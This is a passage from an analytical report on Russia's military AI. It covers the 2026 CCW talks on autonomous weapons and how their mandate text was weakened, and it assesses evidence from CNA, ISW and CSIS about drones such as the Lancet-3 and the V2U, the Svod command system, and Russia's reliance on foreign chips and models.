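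The provision on verifying targets is the most relevant to Shoigu's claim because it would have distinguished a drone that flies to a target a person has approved from one that selects its own. Italy's delegate said that under the adopted text people could exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", which is close to Russia's formula in June. But NV does not report which of the two governments asked for which deletion, so the change can't be attributed to Russia alone.

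The report was still the furthest the GGE had got. Besides describing the weapons, it covers prohibitions, human judgment, ways to reduce risk, and accountability. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". Russia welcomed it too, but told the preparatory meeting that the GGE "should remain a forum for discussions" and that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions.

### The Seventh Review Conference

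In the week before the Seventh Review Conference opened, Russia refused to approve the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings unless the parties restricted when observers could speak. Russia was targeting the European Union, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Russia wanted to confine observers to one slot at the end of the day and to end the whole slot if any party complained that a speaker was being political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers said. The United States and Britain also objected, and both meetings ended without an agenda.

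On Monday 16 November, Russia also blocked adoption of the agenda at the opening session of the review conference, disrupting the start of a meeting scheduled to last only five days, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates discussed autonomous weapons later in the week, partly behind closed doors. On the last day, Egyptian delegates shouted at the chair because they were angry that several non-member countries had been excluded.

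A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within a year, and about a dozen states backed that deadline. The fullest account of what happened to the proposal is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The drafts became weaker as follows:

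| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
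| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

The text's title and purpose both became more limited. By Thursday, a heavily qualified sentence suggested that the new document would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" would be, since the CCW is already a framework.

The 2:00 draft no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Both details come from a writer who wanted the opposite result, and the talks were private. They are still credible because Russia had said publicly in September that it wanted a forum for discussion and no new prohibitions. Press reports also support this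 general account. According to the Associated Press report carried by KSL, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and the Guardian, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, quotes the phrase "to elaborate by consensus".

In 2021 the parties had already told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). In 2026 the parties agreed to produce the instrument itself, which is a small step forward. They did not decide whether it will be binding, and any party can still block it.

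Russian state media presented the outcome as a success. Sputnik's Chinese service reported that the 128 parties had agreed to draw up an instrument regulating these weapons within two years. Its report mentioned disagreements between states and campaigners' disappointment, but not Russia's objections.

### The United States, China and Ukraine

The United States wanted much the same result. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin in September that the American position had hardened over six months, and two others said that Washington had approached at least six governments for support. In November the United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept while Russia was filibustering. The two countries behaved differently, but the American proposal would have taken longer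 than the final mandate and ruled out binding rules from the start. Because Russia kept opposing the word "negotiate", the United States may never have had to decide whether to block it alone.

China told the preparatory meeting that it wanted a "mutually acceptable mandate". By November, China, Iran, Ukraine and many European countries had expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny. The same summary lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, so some of the states counted as willing were reluctant.

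Ukraine was willing to consider a protocol even though its forces use AI to help with targeting, as Mako notes, and it has good reason to want better drones while Russia is attacking it. Governments with very similar technology can take opposite sides in Geneva, so a country's position there is not a reliable sign of what weapons it has.

Russia would have reason to refuse a treaty if it already had fully autonomous weapons, and nearly as much reason if it had none but wanted to keep the option or did not want Western governments to write the rules. The nine-page June 2026 paper names no Russian weapon. Russian diplomats could have made every argument in it whether or not the Uran-9 could choose a target by itself.

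## What outside analysts and the war in Ukraine show

The fullest outside account of Russian military AI is *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), which CNA produced for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. It draws on publicly available Russian laws, official statements, product information, military journals and conference papers. The report is dated 12 May, nine days before Shoigu spoke, so it could not assess his claim.

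The CNA team counted more than 150 AI-enabled military systems at various stages of development. The count shows how widely Russia was experimenting, but it combines unfinished projects with working weapons. The team also said that its study was not a technical review. The military chapter relied mostly on Russian news reports, and many of the people quoted in such sources may not have understood AI.

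The main obstacle was a shortage of skilled people, as many had left for better-paid jobs abroad. The state provided most research money, which some Russians feared would discourage risk-taking, and the industry depended on imported electronics. The Russian military had not decided how much autonomy its systems should have. The prevailing view was that an operator should stay involved in decisions, but some writers thought total autonomy was inevitable, partly because of what they believed the United States was planning.

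In September 2022, seven months into the full-scale invasion, CNA published its analysts' informal reflections. The analysts had found no evidence in open sources that Russian forces were using AI in Ukraine, and they noted the lack of armed ground robots. They added that AI is hard to spot because it usually has no visible signs. Both CNA documents describe Russia before it began using image-recognition drones at the front in 2023.

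### From "low-tech" invasion to the Lancet-3

The first year of the war made Russian claims about AI look empty. In early 2023 Nadibaidze, writing for the Network for Strategic Analysis, contrasted Shoigu's claim with a "low-tech" invasion. The Shahed attack drones, which Russia had adapted from an Iranian design, seemed to have no sensors or target recognition. The maker of the POM-3 landmine said it could tell soldiers from civilians, but experts thought this very unlikely. Nadibaidze expected sanctions and the departure of IT specialists to widen the gap between claims and capability, a prediction that has not held up well for drones.

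The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, reported in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale as of early June 2025. Both were adding machine vision, which lets a drone store the image of a target and follow it even if the target moves or the radio link fails. A person still has to identify the target first.

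In the second half of 2023, the Lancet-3, a drone that explodes on its target, became the first Russian weapon to use machine vision in this way. It was unreliable. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet-3 locks onto an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Ukrainian developers had similar trouble, and one said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. Both armies turned instead to simpler fibre-optic drones.

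ISW also described a drone that fits the title of its report less well. On 18 May 2025, a Ukrainian specialist in radio warfare observed a group of six Russian drones with wings painted different colours. They reportedly found and selected targets themselves and could strike without an operator's approval. ISW did not name the drone, but its warhead, computer and painted wings match the V2U, which Bondar later examined for CSIS.

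ISW regarded these V2U flights as tests but reported 30 to 50 launches a day, or roughly 900 to 1,500 a month if Russia kept up that rate. For comparison, Bondar cites about 400 Lancet launches in September 2025. The V2U figure may be too high, or it may describe a short burst of testing. Otherwise, "not at scale" was already a little out of date.

### Svod and its failed predecessor

Bondar has written two reports on Russian military AI for CSIS, one on command systems and one, from April 2026, on drones. Both use official texts and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, including closed and semi-closed groups where engineers and volunteers discuss technical problems. The channels are especially useful because engineers trying to fix a fault have less reason to hide it than a minister does. Bondar also talked to Ukrainian military personnel and, for the drone report, asked foreign specialists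 on the Russian army to check technical interpretations. Neither report uses classified material.

Since the early 2000s Russia has been trying to link its sensors, commanders and weapons in one automated system. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes the most relevant earlier attempt, the Unified Tactical-Level Control System. The army reportedly used it in exercises in 2016, and it reached production by 2018. In the field it had unreliable data links, worked inconsistently across units and performed poorly under jamming. The paper attributes these problems more to organisation than to technology. The state institutes that build such systems are good at making missiles but slow to develop software, and they still gather requirements largely through paper questionnaires.

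Soldiers made do with civilian programs. They shared live drone video on Discord, a chat service for gamers, and used AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, to plan attacks until a copy containing spyware began circulating among them in early 2025. One of the more successful Russian replacements is Glaz/Groza. A drone operator marks a target on the screen, the software works out its coordinates, and a second person's tablet calculates how to aim the guns. People still choose the target and fire the guns, but the software has cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it from hours to a few minutes.

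Belousov announced a new official system, Svod, in August 2025. Bondar could not tell whether it was new or a reworking of older projects. Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister responsible for digital technology, told the newspaper *Kommersant* in an interview on 24 November 2026 that the ministry had met Belousov's September deadline for putting Svod in every group of forces. He said all six were using it "to one extent or another", which could mean anything from a few headquarters to most of the troops.

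Svod is a set of linked digital services that give soldiers information about, for example, aircraft and radio signals, and let neighbouring units exchange target data. Shcherbinin also stressed that it is not an automated command system. Svod is much less than Russia originally wanted, which supports Bondar's argument that the war pushed the military towards smaller tools with an immediate use. According to *Kommersant*'s *Минобороны займется критичными для армии IT-разработками* (2026), the ministry now also wants to build its most important software itself instead of leaving everything to the defence industry. If the ministry can find the programmers it needs, this would address one of the weaknesses Bondar identified.

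### Better at images than at text

Russian military specialists have rated their own AI by "technology readiness level", a scale from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have only identified the basic principles. At level 3 they have shown that the idea can work, at level 6 they have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in actual use. CSIS reports that the specialists rated computer vision and related work on sensor data at 6 to 9, but language processing at only 1 to 3.

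The difference makes sense because the war produces huge amounts of drone footage, which usually shows whether a drone hit its target. In 2025 the ministry began systematically collecting this footage, along with flight data and strike results, partly to train AI. It links each video to the operator's personal number so that nobody can falsify the results.

The vision rating is too broad to show how autonomous Russian weapons are. It covers both prototypes and proven systems, and it does not distinguish between following a marked target and the harder task of choosing one.

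The low score for language matters because commanders and their staffs spend more than 55% of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents. Russians probably have the basic skills, since the CNA team found in 2021 that language processing dominated Russia's private AI market. Bondar cites the difficulty of military texts and the lack of any language tool certified for secure military use.

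By November 2026 this had begun to change. *Kommersant* reported that the ministry had installed a reference system built on a large language model, as well as a platform where several AI agents work on restricted documents. The military television channel Zvezda reported that more than 1,400 people used the document platform in one day for jobs such as summarising long texts and making tables. This use goes beyond a laboratory experiment, so the old rating looks too low for routine office work. It may still be right for harder tasks, such as understanding a battle plan well enough to improve it.

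Shcherbinin said the ministry was also introducing AI to analyse the battlefield, and that some of it was in combat trials. In *Kommersant*'s summary, such systems combine information from satellites, other sensors and public sources, identify objects, and recommend which ones to attack. They can also suggest a weapon based on speed, range, accuracy and cost. Shcherbinin compared them to products from the American companies Palantir and Anduril.

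RIA Novosti reported the same remarks under a headline about AI "for making decisions in battle", which goes further than recommending targets. Bondar found that Russian doctrine leaves the decision to the commander, and nothing in the interview contradicts this. But Shcherbinin did not name the systems on trial or say how often officers reject their advice. The rejection rate matters because a commander who approves every suggestion within seconds exercises little judgment, even though he is formally in charge.

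### The V2U

Advertising for some of the drones in Bondar's second report went far beyond what engineers had achieved. In 2021 the manufacturer Kronshtadt promoted a combat aircraft that would control a swarm of up to ten small drones. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in combat. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

The Molniya, which volunteers first built in garages out of foam and plywood, has simple AI that works. The operator picks a target and locks onto it, and the drone can finish the attack if jamming cuts the connection. The basic model reportedly cost about $300 at first, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 in September 2025. Its AI is the kind that Russia has clearly deployed in large numbers.

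The V2U appears to go further. Its attack version carries a warhead of up to 3 kg and can fly 40 to 60 km, or more than 100 km with a petrol engine. Bondar gives three main reasons for concluding that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

First, the V2Us that Ukrainians recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have chosen or approved a target during the flight. Those recovered in June and July contained modems for the mobile phone network. The drone has a laser altimeter and can navigate by the terrain without satellite signals.

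The second is the onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin. It reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used neural network that finds objects in images. Bondar says the drone relies on contrast, shape and movement rather than on classifying what it sees. This is puzzling because YOLOv5 normally sorts objects into classes, and ISW says the drone classifies its targets. The difference matters for civilians because a weapon that detects moving, vehicle-shaped objects without classifying them could not distinguish an army truck from a bus.

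The third is how the drones behave. In one reported case in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked together. Groups also seem to scatter when air defences hit one drone, then regroup. Bondar suggests that the drones recognise each other by their wing markings, but says this is an inference.

The May attack is the most alarming part of the case but also the weakest, because it took place before the modem disappeared and an operator could have redirected the drones. The missing radio isn't conclusive by itself either, because a drone without one might fly to coordinates entered before launch, as many missiles do. The argument is strongest when it combines the missing radio with the target-finding software, since there would be little reason to install an expensive computer and an object detector just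 to hit a fixed point. The computer may also help the drone navigate, which would partly explain why it is there, so "likely" seems about right.

### Foreign chips and foreign models

The V2U's computer comes from an American company, and this is typical. Bondar used a Ukrainian military intelligence database that listed more than 5,350 foreign components from Russian weapons in January 2026. Of these, 705 came from drones and could be relevant to AI:

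| Component | Number | Share from US-based companies |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
| Memory | 122 | 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% |

Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total. The figures are based on where each manufacturer has its headquarters, which is often not where Russia bought the part. Most restricted chips now reach Russia through China and Hong Kong.

The table is better evidence about sanctions than about autonomy. Bondar included every processor that could in theory run AI, and says the parts alone do not prove a drone operates autonomously. Individual finds can be more revealing, such as the Jetson Orin that Ukrainians also recovered from a Shahed-136, a type of drone that had seemed primitive in early 2023.

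Russia also depends on foreign software. Bondar finds that Russian developers adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, instead of building their own. They use Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. Export controls can do little about this, since developers can keep running a downloaded model offline. This reliance is hard to reconcile with Putin's demand that defence use only Russian AI, unless an adapted foreign model counts as Russian.

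The evidence for military use of these language models is weaker than for drone vision. CSIS relies heavily on job advertisements from civilian companies and predicts that the military will "likely" draw on the same tools. It found no public evidence of formal partnerships between Russia's big technology companies and the Defence Ministry. Shcherbinin's interview confirms that the ministry now has a language model, but the published summaries do not identify it.

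### Who makes the final decision

Other specialists say that people still choose the targets. In August 2026 Yuri Knutov, a Russian historian of air defence, told the radio station Govorit Moskva that an operator still decides on each strike by the Kub-10ME, a new version of the KUB. Ukrainian specialists reached a similar view of the Lancet after its maker, ZALA Aero, publicised a strike on a fast Ukrainian sea drone. They told Bondar that the flight path in the video looked as if a human pilot was steering.

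Vyacheslav Pshikhopov, who heads a robotics research institute, put it differently from Knutov. He told Zvezda in October 2026 that one advantage of AI is that a drone can decide without waiting for the operator's commands. This could describe either a V2U choosing a target or a Molniya completing an attack on a target its operator has marked.

Most of this disagreement arises because the sources are discussing different weapons. Knutov was talking about the Kub and the Ukrainian specialists about the Lancet, and Bondar agrees that people direct the Lancet's attacks. The V2U is the exception, and evidence about other drones can't show how it works. Russia's official position that humans remain responsible is consistent with both kinds of drone.

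Nearly all the physical evidence about the V2U comes from Ukrainians who examined captured drones. Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russian weapons are dangerous and full of Western chips, and ISW and Bondar both rely on Ukrainian specialists, so their accounts are not fully independent. Still, it is easy to check whether a drone has a modem, and Ukrainians have not always exaggerated how advanced Russian drones are. For example, they expressed doubts about the Lancet that contradicted its maker's claims.

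The captured drones are also an unrepresentative sample. A drone that hits its target mostly destroys itself, so examiners see those that crashed, failed to explode or were shot down by air defences. Neither ISW nor Bondar can say how often a V2U finds a military target, hits the wrong thing or finds nothing. Open sources also leave out classified projects and any software that Russia has tested but not sent to the front. A flight log from one of the later V2Us would be the most useful missing evidence about the drone, because it could show whether someone had loaded a particular target before launch.
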